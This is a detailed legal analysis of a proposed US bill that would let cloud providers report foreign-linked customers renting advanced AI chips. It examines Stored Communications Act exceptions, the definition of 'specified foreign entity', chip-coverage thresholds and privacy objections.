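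The current extension of the cyber information-sharing law runs to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to use the annual defense bill to extend the law's protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). A House bill on frontier AI, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would also renew the law (Cybersecurity Dive).

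### When the government asks first

The government can compel a provider to disclose records that it may not hand over voluntarily. Section 2703, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, sets the procedures. A subpoena is enough for basic facts such as the customer's name, address, length of service and means of payment. More detailed records generally require a court order, and the government must present specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation. CDT thinks logs of internet addresses may be among these records. It adds that investigators looking into terrorism or foreign spying can use a national security letter, a demand that doesn't need a judge's approval.

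Investigators usually seek a warrant for contents, although the Stored Communications Act allows lesser process in some cases. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, propose requiring a warrant for all contents. The *Email Privacy Act* (2026), a pending House bill, would also require warrants for stored contents, with no exception for suspected evasion of export controls.

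BIS can seek some customer information without prosecutors. The Export Control Reform Act gives it subpoena power, and the Stored Communications Act allows administrative subpoenas for basic customer information. Keeping the chips abroad does not prevent this, because the 2018 CLOUD Act clarified that US law enforcement can compel a provider under American jurisdiction to produce data stored in any country (Daskal 2026, *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act*).

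These powers work best when BIS already has a suspect. If nobody outside the cloud company has noticed a customer, BIS does not know whose records to demand. Before November 2026, the standard for a court order was also hard to meet, because a lawful rental gave prosecutors no crime to investigate. The sponsors' case for voluntary reports is strongest when BIS has no suspect, since the provider may be the only party able to supply the first lead.

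### How large the legal risk is

A provider that makes an unlawful report commits no crime under the Act, according to the Department of Justice, but the customer can sue. Section 2707, as published by the law firm Combs Waterkotte, lets a customer who wins recover actual losses and any profit the provider made from the violation, with a minimum award of $1,000. The court can add legal fees, and it can add punitive damages if the violation was willful or intentional. A report to BIS would normally be deliberate, so a provider could not rule out punitive damages.

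The same section gives a complete defense to a provider that relied in good faith on a warrant, court order, grand jury subpoena or statutory authorization. This protects a company that complies with a demand later found to be invalid. A company that reports on its own initiative has no demand to rely on, so it would have to argue that it honestly believed an exception in section 2702 authorized the report, and patriotic motives alone would not be enough. The Cloud Security Act would give it a clear authorization to rely on.

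The danger is probably small in practice. A customer may never learn of a confidential report. If it does, it must sue in an American court, where the provider's lawyers can demand documents about who owns it and what it was training, which a front company would want to avoid. A large loss would also be hard to prove, since a provider can often lawfully end a suspicious contract without telling the government anything. Some federal appeals courts award even the $1,000 minimum only to customers who prove an actual loss. Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office named no provider that had been sued over such a report or had withheld one.

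But a mistaken report could harm a legitimate company and give it good reason to sue, and a program that reported many customers could lead to a class action. Telephone companies faced dozens of lawsuits, some under this Act, after journalists revealed in 2005 and 2006 that they had helped the National Security Agency with warrantless surveillance. Congress passed a law in 2008 to shield them. Cloud companies also sell to foreign businesses and governments that worry about American surveillance, so an unlawful disclosure could cost them far more in lost contracts than in damages.

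The sponsors are therefore right that the risk exists, but the likely financial penalty for a single well-founded report is small. It can still deter a provider from reporting, because a voluntary report earns the company nothing and may lose it a paying customer. Even a modest legal objection is then enough for its lawyers to advise against reporting.

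## The disclosures the bill would allow

The Cloud Security Act would add two exceptions to section 2702 of the Stored Communications Act, one for the contents a provider holds for a customer and one for records about the customer. A provider that met the conditions could send the information to the Commerce Department without violating the Stored Communications Act. But the exceptions are narrower than the sponsors describe. Read literally, they would let a provider disclose contents only when export regulations already require it to, and they might not help a provider that merely suspected a customer.

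The exceptions quoted below come from an amendment to the annual defense bill. Gottheimer drafted the amendment on 17 June 2026, nine days before he announced the Cloud Security Act. In the U.S. House of Representatives' record, the Act (H.R. 9546) has the same heading as the amendment, including the words "exceptions for notifications to the United States Government relating to specified foreign entities". Both would change the two lists of exceptions in section 2702 and the definitions in section 2711, but their wording could differ in places.

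### The conditions for a disclosure

Reports would go to the Department of Commerce, according to Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office. The existing emergency exception is broader because it allows disclosure to any governmental entity. The January draft would have sent the results of identity checks to the intelligence agencies and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Under the June wording, a provider would still need one of the existing exceptions to alert the FBI directly, although Commerce could presumably pass on what it received.

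The two exceptions allow disclosure for different purposes. A provider may disclose contents only where this is "required to comply with" export regulations. It may disclose records for that reason or where disclosure is "required or authorized under the Act", which most likely means the Export Control Reform Act, under which BIS writes its regulations. This makes the exception for records wider, which fits the rest of section 2702, which generally protects contents more than records.

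The provider must also act on a good-faith belief. Section 2702 already uses this standard for emergencies, so a provider that honestly believes there is a danger stays within the law even if there is none. Under the bill, the standard should protect a provider that honestly mistook an independent company for a Chinese subsidiary. It is less clear that the standard would protect an honest mistake about the law, such as a belief that a regulation required a report when none did.

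A provider may disclose only what is reasonably necessary. A report that a customer has concealed its Chinese parent company might need to include the customer's name, ownership documents and payment details, but it would rarely need to include the customer's finished model. The provider makes this judgment first, and a court would review it only if the customer found out and sued. The standard is probably looser than that of the existing exception for protecting a provider's own rights or property, which allows only disclosures "necessarily incident" to that protection.

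A provider that misjudged one of these conditions could not rely on the Act's good-faith defense. Section 2707, as published by Justia, gives a complete defense to anyone who determined in good faith that one of several listed provisions permitted the disclosure. The list includes the exceptions for orders from foreign governments, but the June amendment does not add its own exceptions to it. The same list appears in a more recent copy of the law, PolicyRisk's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

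The provider would have to use the more general defense that it relied on a "statutory authorization". The customer would answer that a statute does not authorize a disclosure that fails to meet its conditions. The two-year time limit for suing starts only when the customer discovers the violation or has a reasonable opportunity to discover it, so a confidential report could lead to a lawsuit many years later.

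### Whether a provider could report a mere suspicion

Suppose a cloud company's compliance officer notices that a foreign customer's bills are being paid from a bank in Shenzhen. No regulation requires the company to report this. The sponsors' descriptions of the bill fit this situation. Gottheimer's office says providers could "voluntarily report suspected misuse", and the Select Committee on China says the bill gives them the tools to "flag suspicious behavior".

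On a literal reading, the company could not use the exception for contents. A disclosure is "required to comply with" a regulation when withholding it would break the regulation, which cannot happen if no regulation requires a report. The same words in the exception for records lead to the same result, so the company would need to find something in the Export Control Reform Act that "authorized" its report.

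The literal reading is not absurd, because Congress has written an exception of this kind before. Section 2702, in FindLaw's copy, lets providers send contents and records to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in connection with a report under section 2258A of the same title, which requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it. The Cloud Security Act would likewise remove the legal obstacle to reporting a customer, but it would leave it to BIS to impose a duty to report.

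Such an exception could also resolve the kind of conflict that CDT and others found between the Stored Communications Act and the reporting rule that the Commerce Department (2024) proposed. It would not have covered that rule, however, because the June amendment refers to export regulations. Commerce based the proposed rule on emergency powers and planned to put it in a different part of its regulations from the export controls. To use the new exceptions, Commerce would have to issue a reporting requirement under the Export Control Reform Act.

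A provider that wanted to report could argue for a broader reading, in which "required to comply with" means "needed in order to comply with". BIS's guidance gives this argument some support. In it, BIS tells exporters to look into "red flags", such as a buyer who is evasive about how it will use a product. An exporter who still has concerns after asking questions should either refrain from the transaction or submit the relevant information to BIS. A cloud company with similar concerns could say that it also needs BIS's answer to be sure it is obeying the rules.

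The argument has two weaknesses. The company could also comply by turning the customer away, without reporting anyone, and the guidance applies only to transactions that the export regulations cover. The November rule strengthens the argument for some rentals abroad, but strengthens it much less for chips in the United States.

The provider has a better argument from the word "authorized," but only for disclosing records. In its regulations, BIS invites anyone who learns that an export violation has occurred, or may occur, to notify the bureau. A court could treat that invitation as authorization under the Export Control Reform Act, since BIS issued the regulations under that law. But the invitation covers only violations, and a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia ordinarily commits none. The provider would have to suspect something unlawful, such as help with missile design, and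 not merely that the customer has a Chinese parent.

A court would probably adopt the literal reading for contents. Courts usually assume that lawmakers who use different words in neighboring provisions mean different things. The June amendment uses "required" for contents and "required or authorized" for records, so "required" can hardly include disclosures that are only permitted. A provider could reply that in June 2026 almost no export regulation required a cloud company to disclose its customers' data, so under the literal reading the exception would cover almost nothing. That reply has some force, but Congress can write an exception for regulations that do not exist yet. A court would give the sponsors' press releases little weight against the text.

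It is less clear whether the bill would allow providers to disclose records. A provider with evidence of a likely export violation would have a reasonable case for disclosing them, but one that knew only that its customer had ties to China probably would not, unless BIS issued a regulation authorizing such reports.

Gottheimer's "voluntarily" is therefore accurate in that the bill itself requires nobody to report, but it is misleading if it suggests that a provider could report whenever it became suspicious. The exception for contents depends on a requirement outside the bill. The January draft would have led to one by ordering Commerce to write identity-check regulations within 180 days. The June wording may reflect that earlier plan, in which an exception for required disclosures would have had an obvious use.

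The sponsors could fix the problem with a small change modeled on the emergency exception, which lets a provider act when it "in good faith, believes" that a danger requires disclosure. A new clause could let a provider disclose records when it believes in good faith that a specified foreign entity is using its chips to evade export controls. Without that change, the bill would still let BIS authorize voluntary reports by regulation, which it cannot do under present law, and decide which records providers could report.

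### Example: a Singapore company with a Shenzhen parent

A Singapore company with a parent company in Shenzhen might rent 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips from an American provider in Virginia. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, running the chips continuously would cost about $2.2 million a month. The cluster would have less than a fifth of the computing power that INF Tech used in Indonesia, so the company could fine-tune an existing model but not train a new advanced one.

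The provider learns of the customer's parent company from a change in the billing address. It wants to send BIS the billing records, which give the customer's name, bank and hours of use, and the training files, which consist of the customer's data and program. In this example, the customer counts as a specified foreign entity and has not consented to disclosure.

| Information | Present law | Bill, read literally | Bill, read broadly |
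|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records | Provider may not volunteer them to BIS | Provider may send them if export law requires or authorizes the report | Provider may send them if it needs BIS's help to comply |
| Training files | Provider may not volunteer them to anyone | Provider may send them only if export regulations require it | Provider may send them only if BIS needs the files themselves to answer |

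Under present law, the provider could still tell Nvidia about the billing records, but it could not show Nvidia the training files.

The bill might change nothing for this rental, even though it is the kind Moolenaar warned about. The chips are in Virginia, so the provider exports no hardware to the customer. Unless the provider has learned something more, it has no export license to apply for and no violation to report, so neither exception applies on the literal reading. The broad reading adds little, because the provider has no export obligation that a report would help it meet.

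The result changes if the provider discovers that the customer is designing a missile guidance system for a country covered by the restrictions on U.S. persons. The provider then needs a license to continue the service. Because the application would have to identify the customer and describe the work, the provider could say that export regulations required it to disclose the billing records. The application might also need a short technical description drawn from the training files, but it would seldom need the files themselves, and the "reasonably necessary" condition would limit what the provider could send.

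If the chips were in the provider's data center in Malaysia and the November rule required a license for this rental, the provider would have a stronger claim that it had to tell BIS about the customer. The bill would thus be most useful where BIS already has a role under the export regulations, and least useful in the United States, where BIS has the fewest other sources of information.

BIS could close this gap by issuing a regulation that authorizes or requires reports about domestic rentals, but it may not have the power to regulate rentals of chips that never leave the country. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed 369 to 22 in January 2026, would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate remote access as well as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The two bills would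 work better together, because the Cloud Security Act would allow cloud providers to hand over the information that the Remote Access Security Act would allow BIS to demand.

### What providers would not have to do

The Cloud Security Act would not require providers to monitor what their customers run, verify who they are, or refuse any of them. It also would not ban rentals to Chinese companies. In the Virginia example, the provider could lawfully continue to rent out all 1,000 chips after learning of the Shenzhen parent.

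This limits how many reports BIS could expect. A provider that does not investigate its customers will rarely form a suspicion, and the bill gives it no reason to start. It may even have a reason not to, because the restrictions on U.S. persons depend on what a provider knows about a customer's weapons work, and a report would create a dated record of that knowledge. If the provider kept serving the customer and the suspicion proved correct, prosecutors could use the report as evidence.

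A cautious provider might avoid this risk by ending the contract and reporting nothing. That would stop one rental, but BIS would not learn about the customer, which could open an account with another provider. The law on child sexual abuse material avoids this problem by requiring providers to report the material once they have actual knowledge of it, but it does not require them to search for it. The sponsors could have adopted the same compromise for cloud customers without requiring identity checks.

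Some providers would still report. They may want good relations with the department that licenses their chip exports, and their staff may object to helping the Chinese military. The bill would be most useful to a provider that already screens its customers and has found clear evidence of an export violation, because the provider could then cite a specific exception, at least for records.

### The privacy objection

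Opponents argue that such exceptions let the government obtain private data without a warrant. The Stored Communications Act normally requires investigators to use a subpoena, court order or warrant, depending on the data they want. In each case, someone outside the investigating agency can limit the request, or the provider at least receives a formal demand that it can challenge. Under an exception, the provider hands over the data without any of these.

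Civil liberties groups and companies made this argument against the 2024 rule. Salgado and Litt objected that the rule would make providers disclose customer records "without legal process". The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics, warned in its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* that providers forced to keep large stores of customer data would attract government demands and cyberattacks. SIIA thought the rule could undermine American efforts on privacy and international data transfers.

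The Cloud Security Act would resolve the complaint that such reports are illegal by changing the law to allow them, but the underlying concern about government access would remain. The warning about stores of data applies less to this bill, which does not require providers to collect anything.

The supporters' reply is strongest for business records. Under *United States v. Miller*, the Constitution gives these records little protection, and BIS can already subpoena a customer's name and payment details without a judge's approval. A voluntary report would mainly mean that the company acts before BIS does. The report would also have to concern a specified foreign entity and include no more than was reasonably necessary. Gottheimer says the bill gives companies "the legal clarity they need to do the right thing", which seems a fair description of its aim when the report is short and covers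 only billing details.

Disclosing contents is harder to defend under the Fourth Amendment. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to make a provider hand over the contents of a customer's emails. Training data and models are different from emails, but they can be just as confidential. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so it usually does not apply when a provider chooses to share a customer's files. But if a regulation forces the provider to share them, the government is in effect carrying out the search. The literal reading of the exception for contents permits the fewest disclosures, but it raises the more serious constitutional problem because all of them would be compulsory.

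Many of the customers involved could not raise that problem in court. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents. A Singapore company with no presence in the United States might also lack Fourth Amendment protection, although the case did not involve data on American servers. American customers could still be affected, because the good-faith standard would protect a provider that mistook an American start-up with Chinese investors for a specified foreign entity.

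Two features of the law would make mistakes of this kind hard to detect. The attorney general must tell Congress each year how many accounts were the subject of emergency disclosures to the Justice Department, but that duty covers only the emergency exceptions, and the official record of H.R. 9546 lists no change to it. Congress would therefore not automatically learn how often providers used the new exceptions. BIS can also issue regulations under the Export Control Reform Act without first asking for public comments, so it could widen the range of permitted reports without the kind of consultation in which CDT and SIIA objected to the 2024 rule.

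The sponsors could meet much of the objection by dropping the exception for contents. Most useful tips would consist of records anyway, and if a tip pointed to a crime, prosecutors could use it to seek a warrant for the customer's files. If the rental was lawful, prosecutors could not get a warrant, so the exception could give the government something new, but the government would also have the weakest reason to read the files in that case.

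## Which customers, services and chips are covered

A provider could use the new exceptions only for certain foreign customers, cloud services and chips. The June amendment defines the customers very broadly, including every Chinese citizen anywhere who is not also an American citizen, national or permanent resident. Its chip list is more exact and closely follows BIS's export controls. The limits on services are the vaguest, because they depend on "advanced AI model", which the amendment does not define.

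### Specified foreign entities

The June amendment takes the term "specified foreign entity" from section 7701(a)(51)(B) of the tax code. The U.S. House of Representatives' official record of H.R. 9546 lists the tax code among the laws the bill cites, so the bill probably uses the same definition. Congress created that definition in *Public Law 119–21* (2025), a tax and spending law that denies some clean-energy tax credits to businesses tied to four "covered nations": China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

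An entity qualifies if it fits any of five categories. The tax lawyer David Burton (2025), in *Lender Rep on Specified Foreign Entity Status*, sets out most of the lists behind them:

- Foreign terrorist organizations, people and companies on the Treasury Department's main sanctions list, those that the attorney general connects with convictions under laws such as the Espionage Act or the Export Control Reform Act, and those that Commerce has found to be harming US national security through unauthorized conduct.
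- Companies that the Defense Department identifies as Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The department added Tencent in January 2025.
- Companies on certain lists kept under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which concerns goods made with forced labor in China's Xinjiang region.
- Six Chinese battery and energy companies, including CATL and BYD, and their successors.
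- "Foreign-controlled" entities. These are the governments of the four nations at every level, their agencies, their citizens, companies organized or mainly based there, and companies that any of these control.

The last category matters most for cloud computing because it includes ordinary Chinese companies that are not on any list. The battery companies are included because Congress was writing rules for energy subsidies. A company on the terrorism or sanctions lists qualifies even if it is from outside the four nations.

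The definition does not name BIS's own trade blacklist, so a company on it would have to qualify in some other way, for example through Chinese ownership or a Commerce finding of unauthorized conduct.

### Subsidiaries and minority stakes

Control of a corporation means owning more than 50% of its stock, by votes or by value, and control of a partnership means owning more than 50% of its profits or capital. Spring, the Singapore company that rents chips in Norway, therefore qualifies if ByteDance owns more than half of it. The Singapore company in the Virginia example also qualifies if its Shenzhen parent has a majority stake.

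Control is harder to establish through longer chains of ownership. Suppose a Shenzhen company owns 60% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a Malaysian company that rents chips. The accounting firm Eide Bailly explains that, under the tax code, stock a company owns can count as belonging to that company's owners. The Shenzhen company would be treated as owning 60% of 60%, or 36%, of the Malaysian company, which is too little for control.

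The Malaysian company can argue that it falls outside the definition. The law requires control by a government, agency, citizen or company of a covered nation, and the Singapore holding company that owns a majority of it is none of these. The holding company itself meets the definition only because of who owns it. The opposing argument is that the words "including subsidiary entities" suggest Congress meant to include every level of a corporate group. The Malaysian company seems to have the better argument on the text, although its reading would let a Chinese group escape the definition by adding a layer of partly owned companies.

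A company with a 30% Chinese shareholder and no other Chinese ties does not meet the definition. TikTok's American joint venture, in which ByteDance kept just under 20%, would fall outside it for the same reason. The 2025 tax law has a looser category, the "foreign-influenced entity", which includes companies in which one specified foreign entity owns at least 25% or several together own at least 40%, but the June amendment does not use that category.

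The law is less clear about a company in which two unrelated Chinese shareholders each own 30%. Together they own a majority, but the law refers to control by "an entity". Congress wrote "one or more" where it wanted to add up several holdings, as in the 40% test, which suggests that the two stakes should not be combined. A provider could reply that federal statutes normally treat the singular as including the plural.

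The law also has an exception for companies whose shares trade regularly on American exchanges or on approved exchanges outside the covered nations. Majority ownership alone does not make such a company a specified foreign entity, unless its controlling owners are themselves specified foreign entities that must report their holdings. Alibaba could not use this exception despite its New York listing. Although it is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, its principal place of business is in China, which is enough by itself to make it a specified foreign entity.

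### Chinese citizens abroad

A Chinese citizen who lives in Toronto and rents a single chip is a specified foreign entity. So are a Chinese doctoral student in Boston on a student visa and an Iranian dissident in Berlin, even if the dissident also holds a German passport. U.S. citizens, nationals and permanent residents are exempt, but permanent residence in Canada or Germany does not exempt anyone.

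The rule also covers companies in which these people own more than half the stock. If the student in Boston starts an American company and keeps 60% of the stock, the company is covered, even if all its other investors, employees and customers are American. It would no longer be covered if the founder became a permanent resident or sold enough shares to hold 50% or less.

This group is much wider than the one the sponsors described. Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office presented the bill as a response to "adversaries like China", not to individual Chinese citizens. A provider can report someone in the group only if the other conditions are also met, including the link to export regulations. But if BIS later authorized reports about all specified foreign entities, a provider could send BIS the student's billing records even if it did not suspect the student of any connection to the Chinese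 government.

The definition would also make nationality matter in a part of the Stored Communications Act that has so far applied regardless of it, as the Ninth Circuit found in *Suzlon*. The bill would not require cloud companies to check their customers' citizenship, but a company that wanted to use the exceptions would need some basis for believing that a customer qualified.

Cloud providers could ask their customers to state that they are not specified foreign entities. Burton describes borrowers in energy finance who ask their lenders to state this in the loan contract, because a project with too much debt from such entities can lose its tax credits. Honest answers would settle most cases, but a front company would probably lie.

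Tax guidance gives providers little help with the difficult cases. In the *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2026), the IRS calls its notice on these rules "limited general guidance" and asks for comments on the definitions. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *New U.S. Tax Guidance on Prohibited Foreign Entity Rules for Tax Credits*, the notice does not clarify the meaning of "specified foreign entity". The Treasury Department may issue further rules, and if courts applied them to the bill, a tax decision about solar farms could change which customers' cloud records a provider may disclose.

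### Middlemen

Ownership tests don't cover a customer that has no Chinese owner but rents chips for a Chinese company. The June amendment addresses this with the words "on behalf of, at the direction of, or for the benefit of" a specified foreign entity.

A company acts on behalf of another when it serves as the other's agent. Yunda Technology did this when it bought Amazon computing time for Shenzhen University, though as a Chinese company it would probably be covered anyway. The words "at the direction of" fit a front company that takes instructions from Beijing or Shenzhen but has no contract showing that it is an agent. They could apply to a company like Megaspeed, whoever owned its shares, if a provider had evidence that a Chinese company was choosing what to run on the chips.

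"For the benefit of" is the widest phrase. An American consulting firm that rents chips in Virginia to fine-tune a model for Alibaba is using them for Alibaba's benefit, even if Alibaba never logs in. A Japanese cloud company that rents machines from an American provider and sells time on them to Tencent is likewise using them for Tencent's benefit. In both cases the provider's records are about a customer that is not a specified foreign entity, so the bill could expose the records of an American business.

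The phrase needs some limit. An American university that publishes a model online benefits anyone who downloads it, including Chinese companies, but it would be strange to say the university rented its chips for their benefit. A court would probably require an intended beneficiary, such as a client who pays for the work or receives the result.

### Cloud services and AI models

The bill applies to a "covered cloud product". Cloud companies sell computing at several levels, the most basic of which is infrastructure as a service (IaaS). With platform as a service, the provider also runs the software for training models, so the customer may only need to upload data and choose settings. Software as a service is a finished application, such as a chatbot in a web browser.

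Gottheimer's January draft, U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), applied only to infrastructure as a service (IaaS). It spelled out the abbreviation without defining the term, and it did not define the chips or models it was concerned with. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, criticized the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act for the same limit. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* points out that an IaaS-only law covers a company when it trains a model on rented machines but not when it trains the model on a managed platform.

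The June amendment largely avoids this problem, because platform and software services can also be covered cloud products. A service appears to count if it gives the customer the computing power of covered chips for work on an "advanced AI model". A platform on which a Chinese company trains its own large model should therefore count, but an online accounting program should not, even if the provider runs it on a machine with an H100.

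Chatbots are harder to classify. A Chinese citizen who pays for an American chatbot is using an advanced model on covered chips, but the provider owns the model and the customer controls very little of the computing. If such use were enough for coverage, the bill would reach millions of ordinary subscriptions. A better reading would cover only customers who train, modify or run a model of their own. That reading would exclude distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, unless the developer also rented the chips for the training.

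The amendment defines an "AI model" as one with at least a billion parameters, the internal numbers adjusted during training. This is a low threshold. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, and models of this size now run on phones. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each word fragment in the training data, so training a billion-parameter model on 20 billion fragments would take about 120 quintillion operations. One H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit speed could finish in about 83 hours, which would cost roughly $250 at $3 an hour.

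The operative phrase is "advanced AI model", but the amendment defines only "AI model". Courts try to give every word in a statute some effect, so "advanced" should add some requirement beyond the billion-parameter minimum, but the text does not specify one. A provider could argue that the drafters meant the defined term, while a customer suing over a disclosure would argue that a small model is not advanced by any ordinary standard in 2026. The Chinese companies known to have made large rentals train models far above the minimum, so the dispute would mainly affect small customers such as the student in Boston.

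Counting parameters also leaves out some powerful scientific models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has fewer than 100 million parameters. A provider may not know the size of a customer's model, and would then have to infer it from the number of chips and the length of the job.

### How to measure a chip

The chip list is the most precise part of the bill. It relies on BIS's measures, beginning with total processing performance:

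TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second. The formula has a 2 because each operation is a multiplication followed by an addition. Nvidia's data sheets already count these separately, so TPP is the published speed multiplied by the bit length. An A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast, which gives the same TPP. When different bit lengths give different results, the highest one counts.

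BIS calculates TPP from a chip's ordinary "dense" speed. Data sheets often list a speed twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. Using the sparse figure by mistake would double the chip's TPP.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimeters. The A100 measures 826 square millimeters, so its density is about 6.0. BIS added this measure in 2023 to stop buyers from linking many smaller chips to get around a limit on individual chips.

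A data-center chip is a "covered integrated circuit" if it meets any of these four tests:

- TPP of at least 4,800.
- TPP of at least 2,400 and performance density of at least 1.6.
- TPP of at least 1,600 and performance density of at least 3.2.
- Memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, interconnect bandwidth (the speed of the chip's links to other chips) of at least 1,100, or a combined total of at least 1,700.

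The table applies the tests to five Nvidia chips, using their published or widely reported specifications. The A100 is the 80-gigabyte version, and both it and the H100 are the versions built for large servers.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 900 | Yes |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 600 | Yes |
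| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 900 | Yes, through bandwidth alone |
| L4 | 1,940 | 6.6 | 300 | 64 | Yes, through density |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 1,008 | 64 | Probably not, as a gaming chip |

The H100 and A100 are clearly covered. The A100 exceeds the 4,800 limit by only 4%, but it would also qualify under the other three tests.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS tightened its rules in 2023, and the chip falls just below the processing limits. Its TPP is 2,368, below the 2,400 threshold. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is also covered if its density is at least 3.2, but the H20's density is 2.9. Without the bandwidth test, the list would not include the H20.

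The bandwidth test makes technical sense because a chip generating a language model's answer must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP but faster memory, so it runs large models well but is poor at training them. BIS told Nvidia in April 2025 that the H20 needed a license for China, and Intel gave its Chinese customers the same three bandwidth limits that month.

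On the natural reading, limiting the list to data-center products excludes the RTX 4090, which Nvidia designs and sells for gaming computers. Its TPP is higher than the A100's, so it would qualify on processing power alone. Some smaller cloud companies do rent out RTX 4090s, and a provider could argue that a card installed in a data center has become a data-center product. That argument would fail if the test is how the manufacturer designed and marketed the chip.

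The L4, by contrast, is a small data-center chip that companies use mostly for video and for running modest models. It is covered because its performance is high relative to its area. Gottheimer's office described the restricted chips as those needed to train cutting-edge models, which doesn't describe the L4 well.

### Comparison with BIS's own list

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls advanced chips mainly under export classification 3A090. BIS (2023) replaced the original entry with two paragraphs that use simpler calculations, after companies complained about its complexity. One commenter had said that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule, though BIS disagreed.

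Paragraph .a of the revised entry covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Paragraph .b covers less powerful chips, with the same minimums as the bill: a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The 5.92 threshold only determines which paragraph covers a chip, and the two paragraphs have different licensing rules. The bill's three processing tests therefore cover exactly the same data-center chips as paragraphs .a and .b together.

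The lists differ in two ways. The bill adds the bandwidth test, so it covers the H20, which falls below the limits in both paragraphs. BIS includes gaming chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, so the RTX 4090 is under export control but probably outside the bill. If so, a provider that found a Chinese customer renting thousands of RTX 4090s could not use the new exceptions to report it.

The bill can also cover a chip that China may lawfully buy. In January 2026, BIS set a maximum memory bandwidth for chips that qualify for case-by-case licensing, whereas the bill sets a minimum for coverage. The H200's bandwidth, about 4,800 gigabytes per second, falls between the two. A Chinese company could own H200s in Shanghai under a license, and the bill would still cover any H200s it rented in Virginia.

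### Commerce's power to change the list

The June amendment would let Commerce change the technical limits after 24 months. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027 and the period ran from that date, the first change could come in early 2029. That is a long wait by the standards of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which created 3A090 in October 2022 and rewrote it in 2023. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) corrected 3A090 in February 2025, and BIS restricted the H20 two months later.

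Faster chips released during those two years would still be covered, because the limits are minimums. The greater risk is that Nvidia or another company designs a chip just below the limits. Nvidia's RTX 6000D, developed for China in 2025, reportedly had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, two short of the limit. BIS could respond by tightening its export rules at once, but the bill's list would stay as it was. A provider might then need a license to export a chip whose rental it could not report under the new exceptions.

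Over time, the fixed minimums would cover too many chips, as ordinary data-center chips reached speeds that only the best ones had in 2020. Commerce could then raise the minimums. It could also lower them without a new vote in Congress, which would expose more customers' records to disclosure.

A rival amendment to the defense bill, filed in late June under the name of Representative Brian Mast, has matching chip tests but gives Commerce less freedom to change the limits. The 24-month wait would begin only when Congress receives a national AI strategy, so a late strategy would delay any update. Commerce would also have to meet further conditions before changing the limits.

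## Identity checks on cloud customers

A provider can apply these definitions only if it knows who its customer is, and the June amendment would not require it to find out. Moolenaar's statement that the bill would "require" verification matches only the January draft, which would have ordered the Commerce Department to write know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud companies. Commerce proposed such rules in 2024 but does not appear to have finished them.

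### Which text the sponsors announced

The U.S. House of Representatives record describes H.R. 9546 as adding exceptions to a privacy law. Such an exception can allow a company to make a report, but it doesn't by itself require the company to check its customers' identities.

The rules would show whether "specified foreign entities are accessing United States data centers" for AI training, according to both the January draft and Ripon Advance. Ripon Advance had evidently seen that draft. It called the bill untitled, although Gottheimer's office was already using the name Cloud Security Act, and it cited "the bill's text" for a sentence that repeats the draft's heading almost word for word.

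The Select Committee on China ended its press release with a link to the bill's text, and Ripon Advance drew on that release for most of its article. The link probably led to the draft, but this is inferred from the matching words, and Ripon Advance could have obtained the draft from a congressional office.

Other coverage followed Gottheimer's description. On the day of the announcement, the news agency IANS reported in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) that providers could report misuse voluntarily. The press release from Gottheimer's office contains both versions, describing voluntary reports and then quoting Moolenaar on verification. Moolenaar's staff may have written the quotation for the January draft and not revised it when the bill's text changed.

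### What the January draft would have required

The House draft gave Commerce 180 days to write regulations requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. If "an entity associated with a specified foreign entity" was using the service, the provider would also have had to send the verification to the intelligence agencies and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

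The draft did not define "associated with", which sounds looser than majority ownership. A company with a 30% Chinese shareholder is not a specified foreign entity, but it might be associated with one.

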